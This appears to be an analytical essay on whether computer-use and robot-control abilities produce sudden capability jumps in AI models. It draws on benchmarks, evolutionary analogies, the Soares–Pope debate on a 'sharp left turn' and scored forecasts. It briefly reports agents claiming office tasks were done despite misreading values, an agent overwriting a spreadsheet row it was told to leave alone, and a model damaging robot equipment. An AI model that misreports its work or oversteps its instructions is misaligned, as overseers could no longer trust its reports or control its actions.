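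Clicking is no longer the main obstacle for the best models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) split 305 computer tasks into about nine stages each and used a model to judge whether each action helped to complete a stage. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of useful clicks rose from 86.3% to 92.5%, and the share of useful drags and other mouse movements rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. Yet the share of tasks completed rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%. Some weaker models still have trouble clicking accurately. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks were useful, and it often missed targets as basic as a window's close button.

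Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a top score of 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Five agents lost no points to clicking or typing errors. Agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. The top models scored two or three points higher with code tools than with the browser, at a third to a half of the cost. In these programs, controlling the screen is now mostly a slower way for a model to do what it can do with code.

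### What longer tasks show

XLANG Lab released a harder test in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent is asked to claim travel expenses. It has to read the company's rules, collect receipts from email and charges from a bank's website, find the employee's details in an old report, and respond to a new email that arrives partway through.

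Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass them all to complete the task. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the first test.

Most of that drop is what one would expect from the length of the tasks. If every task took the median time, METR's formula would give Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 13 minutes on the old test and 20 minutes on the new one. But length doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models.

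Scores have since risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% for partial credit in September, and AnotherWrapper's score tracker, *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), lists it at 41.7% for full completion. About half of the gain in partial credit came from testing Claude Fable 5, which earned 66.1%. That model was available in June but was not among those tested in the paper.

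One kind of failure comes from working one screenshot at a time. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. The model finds the button that closes it and works out where to click, but the button has moved by the time the scaffold clicks. A person can click a moving button without thinking. More accurate aim wouldn't help the model, because its screenshot is out of date. It would need to see the screen continuously or act much faster. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing like this, so the test provides little evidence of how models would cope with work on such screens.

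Most of the other failures had little to do with seeing or clicking. Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that changed the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 skipped the spreadsheet program, edited the file's underlying code, and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave unchanged. Across the test, it spent 78% of its effort on code, files and other methods that bypassed the screen. An agent that worked only with text could make nearly all of these mistakes, so better vision and clicking alone wouldn't fix them.

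## Has giving AI models robot bodies produced a jump?

Since June 2026, AI models have improved at controlling simulated robots much faster than in the previous three years. New bodies don't explain this, because the robots had cameras and arms all along. In the most direct comparison, two OpenAI models controlled the same simulated arms through the same interface. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded 0.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 22.5%. Tests on physical robots are much smaller and have had more modest results.

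### How a picture and an instruction become a movement

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the apple in the drawer", and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that can already process images and text, then train it on recordings that pair camera images with the movement that followed.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, writes each movement as a short string of numbers, using the 256 slots described earlier. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second. Many newer models instead attach a second network that produces a whole stretch of continuous movement at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, trained such a network by mixing demonstrated movements with random noise:

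mixture = (1 − *τ*) × noise + *τ* × demonstrated movement

Here *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network gets the mixture, the value of *τ*, the arm's position, and the first model's internal representation of the images and instruction. It learns to predict the demonstrated movement minus the noise.

Suppose the right movement is 2 centimetres forwards and the noise is −1, or 1 centimetre backwards, so the difference is 3. When the robot is working, the network starts from −1 and adds a quarter of the predicted difference four times, giving −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2. It does this for every joint or direction at once and, on one test, for 16 moments in time. The robot carries out the movements for the first eight, then takes new pictures.

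Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. RT-2's recordings came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. People can also collect data without a robot, by doing chores with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera or by filming their own hands. In simulation, software can turn a few human demonstrations into many more.

### What RT-2 learned from the web

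RT-2 and its predecessor, RT-1, learned from the same robot recordings, but RT-2 had first trained on images and text from the web. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) compared RT-2 with RT-1 and other systems in about 6,000 trials. RT-1 and RT-2 did about equally well on familiar tasks. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. Its best version succeeded more than three times as often on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot recordings, such as moving a can to the person with glasses.

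RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, with up to 55 billion parameters against 35 million. But size alone doesn't explain the gain, because a 5-billion-parameter version did very badly when the team trained it without starting from the web-trained weights.

This was another overhang. The original model could already recognise glasses, and control of an arm let it use that knowledge. But the gain was limited, because RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It could work out that a rock would serve as a hammer, but it could only make the kinds of movements shown in the robot recordings.

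### Is there a threshold in data or model size?

If robots needed a critical amount of data, their success rate would stay low until they reached that amount and then rise sharply. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, tested this with recordings from handheld grippers. The researchers trained versions of one model on different amounts of these recordings, gave each version the same further training on robots, and tested them on four household tasks in new rooms.

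| Handheld-gripper data (hours) | Success on real robots |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of gripper data helped most, and each later doubling added six to eight percentage points to the success rate. If each further doubling added six points, reaching 95% would take about 3.3 doublings, or roughly 200,000 hours. Success also rose with model size, from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 75% at 5.1 billion and 79% at 10.5 billion. Neither pattern suggests a threshold. The data also widened the range of tasks the model could do. Success at putting shoes away rose from zero without the gripper data to 75% with all of it.

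Yu and colleagues' results look more like a threshold. They connected language models of different sizes to the same kind of movement network without changing the language models' weights. On simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, models with 2 to 32 billion parameters scored between 43% and 46%, while a model with 552 billion scored 54.9%.

However, they tested no models between 32 and 552 billion parameters. The largest model also came from a different developer, had a different design, and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation. Any of these differences could have caused the gain. On an easier set of tasks, average success rose more evenly, from about 91% with 2 billion parameters to 94% with 32 billion and 96% with 552 billion.

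A larger model may be most useful when demonstrations are scarce. On one group of tasks, the largest model scored 87.8% after ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model needed 50 to reach 85.6%. When a real robot had to pass a phone charger from one hand to the other and plug it in, the largest model succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the small one in four. If the two were equally good, the larger one would do at least that much better by chance about 3% of the time.

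But π0.5, a much smaller model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Its language model had already trained on a lot of robot data, and that training seems to have made up for most of the difference in size. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) also found that extra pre-training helped a real robot handle unfamiliar objects. The robot succeeded 90% of the time on two such tasks, compared with 73% and 65% when it used a model without that training.

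### General models that control robots directly

The best evidence for a jump comes from general models that researchers connected to a robot without retraining them. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the positions of the arms. It replied in text with a target position for one or both hands, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements.

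The table compares success rates for two general models and two models trained to control robots. DM0.5 was the best robot model on the public leaderboard at the time.

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | π0.5 | DM0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended instructions | 2.8% | 31.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Changed objects or layouts | 0.0% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 1.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47.4% |
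| Many steps | 0.0% | 8.3% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| Average | 0.9% | 22.5% | 6.9% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 after five months. All-or-nothing marking didn't create this jump, because the gap was just as wide with partial credit, where GPT-6 Astra scored 29.0 points out of 100 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.1. The size of the jump again depends on the baseline, though, because GPT-6 Astra was only about three points ahead of the best robot model. It also had written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring, which the robot models had not received.

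The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra can't have come from a new modality, because both models had the same inputs and controls. GPT-5.5 could already move the arms, but it almost never completed a task. Zhang and colleagues gave neither model any robot training, but OpenAI may have included robot data in its own training.

GPT-6 Astra was often better at deciding what to do than at doing it. In one mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while a robot model called G0.5 succeeded 90% of the time. When the task was to arrange digits into the largest possible number, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60% of the time and no robot model reached 5%.

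*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) therefore combined the two kinds of model. π0.5 proposed each stretch of movement, and GPT-6 Astra accepted or replaced it. π0.5 supplied 86% of the steps the pair took. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 13, and π0.5's published results imply about eight. The improvement resembles o3's when it got help with clicking.

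On a simpler set of pick-and-place tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with π0.5, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18.

General ability is still an unreliable guide to robot skill. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models improved with practice on 18 manipulation tasks, and found that models with similar average scores on public benchmarks could differ widely on these tasks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that stronger general models control robots better under matched conditions, but that the best model varies between tests and the early results need replication.

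### Did progress speed up in 2026?

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts 44 robot-controlling models and the tasks from four simulated benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that every task has the same slope and the units are Elo points, as in chess. A model with the same rating as a task should score 50% on it, and every extra 120 points or so doubles the model's odds of success. The method also allows for a model being unusually good or bad on a particular benchmark. To check the scale, the researchers hid a model's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The predicted averages were off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when they used other models' average scores.

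Across all 44 models, ratings rose by about 171 points a year, so the odds of success on a given task doubled every 8.5 months. The highest rating rose by about 70 points a year until the release of G0.5 in June 2026, and has risen by about 730 points a year since then.

Over the six months to October 2026, the best rating rose by about 280 points. At the earlier rate of 70 points a year, it would have risen by 35, so the extra 245 points equal 3.5 years of earlier progress. That is several times larger than the jump that came with reasoning models. But the rise was spread over a series of eight record-setting models, so it looks more like a change in slope than a single jump. A few months of data can't show whether the new rate will last.

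The old rate may also be too low. It depends heavily on RT-1, which Yang and colleagues rated only on a benchmark that includes tasks for Google's robot. If RT-1's rating is 200 points too high, the old rate would be about 130 points a year, and the recent rate would still be more than five times as fast. Unadjusted scores also show the speed-up. On one benchmark with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

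The cause is unclear. Six of the eight highest-rated models predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do, but the top model, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is an ordinary vision-language-action model. GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite.

All of these results come from simulation, where high scores can be fragile. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of its attempts on LIBERO, an older benchmark, but ranked only 38th of the 44 overall. On another benchmark, randomising the scene typically cut an expected score of 50% to 8%.

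### Self-driving cars and coffee

Self-driving has a longer real-world record. In 2025, METR used reports from Tesla owners to estimate how far the cars' software could drive before a person had to take over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random and *k* hours apart on average, the chance of driving for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to 50% when *t* = *k* × ln 2, so a car that needs help every ten hours on average has a 50% time horizon of about 6.9 hours.

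This horizon doubled about every 20 months, or grew roughly 50% a year. The horizon for software tasks has a longer-run doubling time of seven months, which means it more than triples in a year. Cars had already had cameras and control of the steering for a long time, so the slower growth in driving is evidence that a system's use of an action modality can improve slowly for years after the system gains it.

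Tesla's 20-month doubling time for how long a car drives without help is weaker evidence about robots in general. Owners may use the software only on roads where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead. The figure also can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 8.5 months, which is the doubling time for the odds of success on a fixed task.

In January 2026, METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR mentions this in one line of the post and doesn't describe the test, the number of attempts, or whether Claude controlled a robot or gave instructions to a person. The figure is a reminder that a model can be much worse at physical chores than at programming, but it can't support a trend. It also predates GPT-6 Astra by eight months.

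### Has robot training improved other skills?

If acting in the physical world makes a model more intelligent in general, training on robot data should improve its language, mathematics or reasoning. The main experiments with RT-2, Xiaomi's model and ScaleVLA measured success on robot tasks, so they can't show whether those abilities improved. ScaleVLA couldn't have shown an improvement even with other tests, because its language model's weights never changed.

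The developers' training methods suggest they were more worried about damaging the models' existing abilities. Brohan and colleagues kept images and text from the web in RT-2's training so that it would not forget what it had learned from them. The robot then handled unfamiliar situations better than it did when trained on robot data alone. Xiaomi mixed one part image and text data with nine parts gripper recordings, also to preserve the original model's abilities.

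A proper test of whether robot data helps a model solve written problems would be to train two copies on the same text and images, add robot data to one, and compare their scores. Similar experiments found that adding pictures did little for language ability. Robot data might help more because it records the consequences of actions, but the results from RT-2 and GPT-6 Astra show only that general knowledge helps with robot control.

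### What slows robots down, and whether simulation or video can help

Text and images for training a language model already exist in huge quantities, but someone has to record most robot movements. Xiaomi's researchers describe teleoperation as slow, expensive and limited by the number of robots. The recordings also tend to cover a narrow set of tasks in a few places. Recording with handheld grippers avoids some of these problems, and Xiaomi trained its full model on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. Another model labelled all of them in about two weeks. Xiaomi still needed about 10,000 hours of further data, mostly from real robots, to adapt its model to robot bodies and ordinary instructions.

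Models that predict how a scene will change did well in Yang and colleagues' ranking, which supports the view that video will remove the shortage. Developers generally build these models on video models, which can learn how objects move from footage without any motor commands. But video doesn't record how hard a hand pressed or how a grip felt, and robots still handle contact badly. In the charger test, every failure with the charger in its usual place came while the robot was trying to plug it in.

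Simulation can supply demonstrations and lets a model retry easily. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra study the demonstrations provided for training and write its own notes and helper programs before each test. With this preparation and ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded on 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts, about three times its rate with the normal step limit. The notes helped less when the test differed from the demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a single demonstration from a different layout lowered the success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%.

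Extra attempts helped much less in the same study's tests on eight kinds of real robot setup. A robot can't undo a spill or a broken part, and safety rules and mechanical limits restrict how long it can keep trying. GPT-6 Astra did well at picking things up from a table but still had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

Speed and cost are also obstacles for general models. In one of the Galbot team's simulations, 30 seconds of walking required 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, which averaged about 40 seconds each and took almost 2.8 hours in total. The simulation was mostly paused during that time, but a real robot would have fallen over. Direct control of the arms on RoboDojo used about 23 million tokens per attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* prices its own runs at a dollar per million tokens, and at that rate each RoboDojo attempt would cost roughly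 $23.

Specialised models are much faster. ScaleVLA took about 0.4 seconds to produce each stretch of movement on the real robot, and other systems let a general model make occasional decisions while a fast controller handles balance. These designs reduce the delay, but they don't make physical trials safe or cheap. RoboDojo also has a version for real robots. Zhang and colleagues began testing GPT-6 Astra on physical arms but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

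## How far does the comparison between evolution and AI hold?

Evolution and AI development are most alike in that the effect of a new ability depends on what the animal or model can already do. The comparison is much weaker as evidence about the speed of progress, because biologists count species while AI researchers score models on tasks. The rise of human culture is the evolutionary event most like a general jump in capability, but people disagree about what it implies for AI.

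### What corresponds to what

Mutations are random, whereas engineers usually change a technology on purpose and customers then decide which versions last. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* treats this as a key difference between biological and technological change. It also affects most of the comparison with AI:

| | Evolution | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | Inherited traits, mainly through random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Designs, training data and training methods, which developers choose |
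| What selects | Survival and reproduction | Test results, then customers |
| What counts as success | More descendants, or more species in a clade | Higher scores, more tasks, more users |
| What a new trait costs | Energy, materials and sometimes other options | Data, computing power and sometimes older skills |
| How fast it spreads | Over many generations, and mostly to descendants | To a model's users on release, and to rival developers in months or years |

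New abilities have quite similar drawbacks in evolution and AI. Jablonski notes that the throat jaws that helped some fish specialise also limit the size of their prey, and seem to have made it harder for them to evolve to eat other fish. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how a neural network that learns one task and then another overwrites what it learned first. Training on both tasks together prevents this, which is why RT-2's developers kept web data in its robot training. A developer who dislikes the result can also go back to the earlier weights, but a lineage has no equivalent option.

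Evolutionary biology and AI research differ most in how they measure success. A biologist who asks whether eyes sped up evolution usually counts species or genera. The closest biological equivalent of a benchmark score is a test of how well an animal performs a task, such as the experiment on whether electric fish noticed a changed pulse. A trait can improve performance on such a test without producing new species, so we can infer little from the mixed evidence on diversification about whether a new modality will raise benchmark scores.

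Entering a new adaptive zone closely resembles gaining a wider task range in AI. A lizard that can stay in the trees and a model that can operate a spreadsheet can both use something that was closed to them before. Success may come later than access, however. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* distinguishes a novelty, which is a new trait, from an innovation, which is the trait's later ecological success. By that distinction, image input was a novelty when OpenAI demonstrated it in March 2023, and could become an innovation only after the public was able to use it six months later.

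The nearest AI counterpart of a diversification rate is the rate at which new kinds of application appear minus the rate at which existing ones disappear. But this is a poor measure of capability, because diversity can fall while capability rises. Suppose 50 companies sell separate programs for reading receipts, invoices, menus and so on. If one general model learns to read them all, 40 of those companies might close.

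*Culture's building blocks* quotes a claim that technology follows a "Cambrian pattern", in which inventors of guns, bicycles, cars and aeroplanes first tried radically different forms, and then a few designs became dominant. The claim is about the variety of designs and doesn't imply that cars or aeroplanes improved fastest in their early years. Pratt's forecast of an explosion in the variety of robots therefore fits the biology better than Li's forecast about what AI will be able to do does.

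### Which biological patterns carry over?

Evolved traits often take a long time to have a large effect, and computer use looks similar. Models could already click in 2024 but took about two years to reach the human baseline on OSWorld. The comparison helps explain this delay, because one cause of lags in biology is that a trait is incomplete. o3's ability to click seems to have been incomplete too, since its score more than doubled once a second model chose where to click.

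Tools fit this pattern less well, since some doubled a model's score on reading charts as soon as Anthropic supplied them. Delays in AI are also likely to be shorter, because developers can work out which part is missing and build it.

New senses seem to be most useful to animals that can act on them. Electric fishes are a good example, and simulations offer some support. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, 2025) let eyes and behaviour evolve together in simulated agents, and selection for different tasks produced different kinds of eye. AI agents that use a screen or a robot arm fit this pattern, because a model that can see a button but can't press it will not complete the task.

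The comparison with evolution doesn't fit AI assistants. Most animals have to act on what they sense themselves, but a person can act on an assistant's answer. A model that learns to read photographed receipts is therefore useful immediately, even if it gains no new way of acting.

Groups that arrive early can also leave fewer opportunities for later ones, as de Queiroz suggested for eyes. The AI case that looks most similar is office work in a browser, where learning to click added little because models could already do the tasks slightly better and more cheaply with code. Jablonski describes the reverse in evolution, where mass extinctions remove the dominant groups and once-marginal ones diversify. Within about 10 million years of the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, mammals had produced bats and the ancestors of whales.

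But this is only a resemblance. Latecomers among animals do badly because others have taken the food or the space, whereas one model's success at a task doesn't stop the next model from succeeding at it. Companies do compete for customers, so the pattern may help explain how many products succeed, but it doesn't explain how capable the models are.

Evolution and AI are most alike in that a trait's effect depends on what the lineage or model already has. Electric fishes diversified rapidly only where they had both flexible signals and fine perception. Similarly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same cameras and robot arms, but only GPT-6 Astra could do much with them.

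The same arithmetic can explain both cases. If a task requires two independent abilities, the chance of success is the product of their success rates. A model that chooses the right action 80% of the time and clicks accurately 20% of the time succeeds 16% of the time. Raising its clicking accuracy to 90% increases its overall success rate to 72%. With the same improvement in clicking, a model that chooses the right action only 20% of the time would go from 4% to 18%.

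Chart reading is an exception, because tools fixed about the same share of failures in stronger and weaker Claude models. The arithmetic is a real explanation, but it applies to anything with several parts that all have to work, so someone who already knows the AI results learns little more about AI from the fish.

### Overhang and latent traits

An overhang also has a biological counterpart. Wagner's *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?* discusses latent traits, which are by-products of other traits and become useful only in a different environment. For example, some bacteria from soil with little or no human contact can live on ciprofloxacin, a synthetic antibiotic that they have probably never encountered. Many enzymes also carry out a few weaker side reactions besides their main one. About 37% of the metabolic enzymes in the gut bacterium *E. coli*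 do this, and their known side reactions could help it survive on 19 additional nutrients.

Wagner distinguishes two things that can delay a useful new trait. Sometimes the environment offers an opportunity but the organism lacks the mutation to use it. In one laboratory experiment, *E. coli* took about 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to live on citrate that was there all along. In other cases the organism already has the ability but the environment has to change. Grasses existed 30 million years ago but became dominant only millions of years later, when the climate grew drier. Technology has similar cases. People in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys before Columbus arrived, but they had rough terrain and no large animals to pull carts.

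In AI, the interface plays the part of the environment. Suppose there are *U* possible tasks, a model has the knowledge and skill for a share *a* of them, and its interface allows a share *c*. If the two are independent, as in the simplest version of Wagner's model, then

tasks waiting for a better interface = *U* × *a* × (1 − *c*)

tasks waiting for a better model = *U* × *c* × (1 − *a*)

With 1,000 tasks, *a* = 60% and *c* = 20%, 480 tasks need only a better interface and 80 need only a better model. An interface that allowed every task would add all 480 at once. For a weaker model with *a* = 10%, it would add only 80.

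Wagner warns that independence will often fail in nature, and it probably fails in AI too. A model that has never controlled a hand is likely to be worst at the tasks that need one, so the formula overstates the gain. Latent abilities also tend to be weak at first. An enzyme's side reactions, for example, are usually slow and may need further mutations to improve.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model learns about vision from text before it processes any images. The researchers trained small language models on different mixtures of text, then attached an image encoder and gave each model the same short visual training. Models did better on visual questions as the share of code, mathematics and science in their text rose to 75%. For questions that require reasoning, this benefit appeared with three different image encoders. Text describing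 how things look also helped, but only a small amount was needed.

When the researchers then removed the perception exercises from the visual training, the models got much worse at reading text and charts. Removing the visual reasoning exercises had only modest effects. This suggests that the models had learned much of their reasoning from text but still had to learn perception from images. The comparison is uneven, though, because the original collection contained about 1.8 million perception exercises and only 0.6 million reasoning exercises.

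If Han and colleagues are right, adding vision unlocks some abilities at once, and the model must learn the rest slowly. This fits the performance of leading models, which reason well about images but still misread them. Choosing better text also had a small effect. In one search, where reasoning text made up at least half of every mixture, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%.

### Why AI jumps could be larger

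An AI model can have far more latent ability than a bacterium. It may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of how people use spreadsheets or robot arms before a developer connects it to one. Developers also choose which modality to add and can look for the one that would let the model use the most latent ability, whereas mutations occur without regard to what would be useful.

New abilities also spread much faster in AI than in evolution. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 has a trait that lets it leave 1% more descendants each generation than the others. The ratio of bacteria with the trait to those without it grows by 1% each generation, so it takes ln(99 × 9,999) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations, for the trait to reach 99% of the population. A developer can release a new modality to all of a model's users in a day.

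However, fast copying makes the effect on society more sudden without improving the model. Deliberate development can make jumps smaller, because developers test and release early versions that work badly, as they did with computer use. A large overhang produces a jump only if the missing part arrives suddenly and works well.

### Language and culture

Language is the evolutionary change most likely to support the forecast of a general jump. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* includes it among the major transitions in the history of life, along with the origin of cells and of multicellular life. People can use language to pass on what they have learned, and later generations can improve on it. *Eureka!* calls this "cultural ratcheting" and points out that new technologies are often the work of many people over a long time. For example, a child can now learn in a few weeks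 a method of arithmetic that took centuries to develop.

Yet language would fail the test that many biologists apply to key innovations, which is whether a trait led to more species. Only one species of human is alive today, while our closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, are two species. Language may still have made a wider range of tasks possible than any other trait.

Our ancestors could already hear and make sounds before they had language. Speech probably required better control of the voice, but the larger change was a shared code that let people use these abilities to exchange knowledge. Language is therefore evidence that capability can jump, but weaker evidence that a new modality would cause the jump.

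### Soares's "sharp left turn" and Pope's reply

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, bases a forecast on human evolution. He expects an AI system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering at some point, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats, much as people landed on the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls such a change a "sharp left turn", and expects whatever had kept the system's behaviour safe to fail at the same time.

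His evidence for suddenness is that humans "sharply kinked" the trends in how fast and how high animals could fly and how much they could carry. As a reason to expect similar suddenness in AI, he argues that accurate and useful thinking has a simple underlying structure, so many kinds of training will lead a system towards it. He acknowledges the objection that humans pulled ahead because of culture, but chooses not to argue the point there.

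The dates partly support that objection. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people first flew in a balloon in 1783, so more than 99.9% of our history had passed before anyone flew. Individual intelligence alone can't have been enough. Soares could reply that chimpanzees have never built a balloon, so better brains were necessary, and that 300,000 years is very short by evolutionary standards.

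The AI researcher Quintin Pope develops the objection about culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which compares the speed of learning within a lifetime with the speed of biological evolution. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species slightly once. In other animals, according to Pope, what each generation has learned is lost when it dies. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

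On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the jump came from removing a bottleneck that had wasted nearly everything they learned. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than into millions of small ones that they train and delete.

AI developers train each new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier work would gain them little because each model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Recovering all of that work would help, but by far less than a factor of 100,000.

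Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap", since explaining one development doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant. He is right, but Soares's evidence for a sudden jump is this one development, so Pope's argument would still seriously weaken that evidence if Pope is right about the cause.

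We know too little about how human culture took off to be confident that AI can have no equivalent. Many animals learn from one another, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools partly by watching their mothers. If our ape-like ancestors passed on one part in 100,000 of what they learned, an increase to one part in 10,000 would have made culture accumulate ten times faster, not 100,000 times. Something else would then have to explain the jump in human capability. Language could explain it, if a shared code was of little use until it was nearly complete.

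AI models may also have their own bottleneck in learning without new outside information. One commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* pointed out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Language models at the time had no reliable way to keep improving themselves like that, and the commenter thought that finding one could lead to very rapid progress. Another commenter expected no unusual jump, because developers already had crude methods for this and could improve them gradually.

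Reasoning models are a partial test because they learn from their own attempts at problems. The jump in capability they brought was larger than one might expect from the sceptical commenter's argument, but far smaller than the change culture made to human life.

The same commenter also argues that AI has a "massive culture overhang". Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to draw on, whereas a model that became good enough at scientific reasoning could suddenly make much better use of everything on the internet. The commenter supports this mostly with intuition and an analogy to how children learn. Even if the argument is right, the model would need better understanding, which a new camera or robot arm wouldn't supply.

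Pope thinks rapid progress could still happen if AI systems took over AI research, or if they sought out data that would teach them new skills. For example, an AI system might set up a fast cycle of collecting and analysing biological data. A new action modality could matter here, because the system would need some way to run experiments. This cycle is close to Li's "virtuous cycle" of seeing and doing. But Pope expects the gains to be less general than those from human culture, since a system that collects biological data will mostly get better at biology.

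Experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter. Another commenter imagines a person who needs a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI system that needs an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment itself takes three weeks, the person averages one success every eight weeks and the AI system about one every four. The system therefore succeeds only twice as often, even though it designs experiments at least 40 times as fast.

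## Should forecasters expect a sudden expansion from the next modality?

Forecasters should usually expect models to use a new modality badly at first and to improve over several years. The main exception is a modality that provides the last thing models need to do certain tasks. In both cases, a long-range forecast depends more on how fast models improve than on when the modality arrives.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

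Nobody can properly score Pratt's 2015 forecast of an explosion in robotics, because he gave neither a date nor a measure of success. The tagline in *Gill Pratt* (Siegel, 2015) was that growth would "likely be explosive" once it began in earnest. A forecast like this can't fail, since its supporters can always say the growth hasn't begun yet.

Pratt proposed that deep learning and shared experience would reinforce each other. Deep learning did become central to robotics, and RT-2 learned from the pooled recordings of 13 robots. But the best rating on simulated robot tasks rose slowly until June 2026, almost 11 years after his article. Pratt now runs the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). According to TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he thinks humanoid robots are advancing as their AI improves, but still sees problems with reasoning, data and hype.

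*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, makes forecasts that are much easier to score. Two of them are for OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer through the screen. Agents would score 65% in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and in early 2026 a fictional company would release a model that scored 80%. A co-author later explained that "mid 2025" meant the last day of the period, at the end of August. By the same rule, "early 2026" ends in April.

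| Forecast | Deadline | Best single model | Best multi-part agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | End of August 2025 | 43.9% by August, 62.9% by October | 60.8% by August, 69.9% by October |
| 80%, publicly released | End of April 2026 | 72.1% by March, 80.4% by May | 74.5% by March, 83.6% by May |

In mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reported a top score of 45.2%, about 20 points below the first forecast, and took this as a reason to expect slower progress. Eleven weeks later a multi-part agent reached 70%, and *Checking in on AI-2027* called the forecast remarkably accurate. The best score rose by about five points a month from April to October, so a 20-point shortfall meant a delay of only about four months. The forecast came true about a month late if multi-part agents count, and later if they don't. XLANG Lab also repaired the test that July, so the forecast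 and the outcome refer to slightly different tasks.

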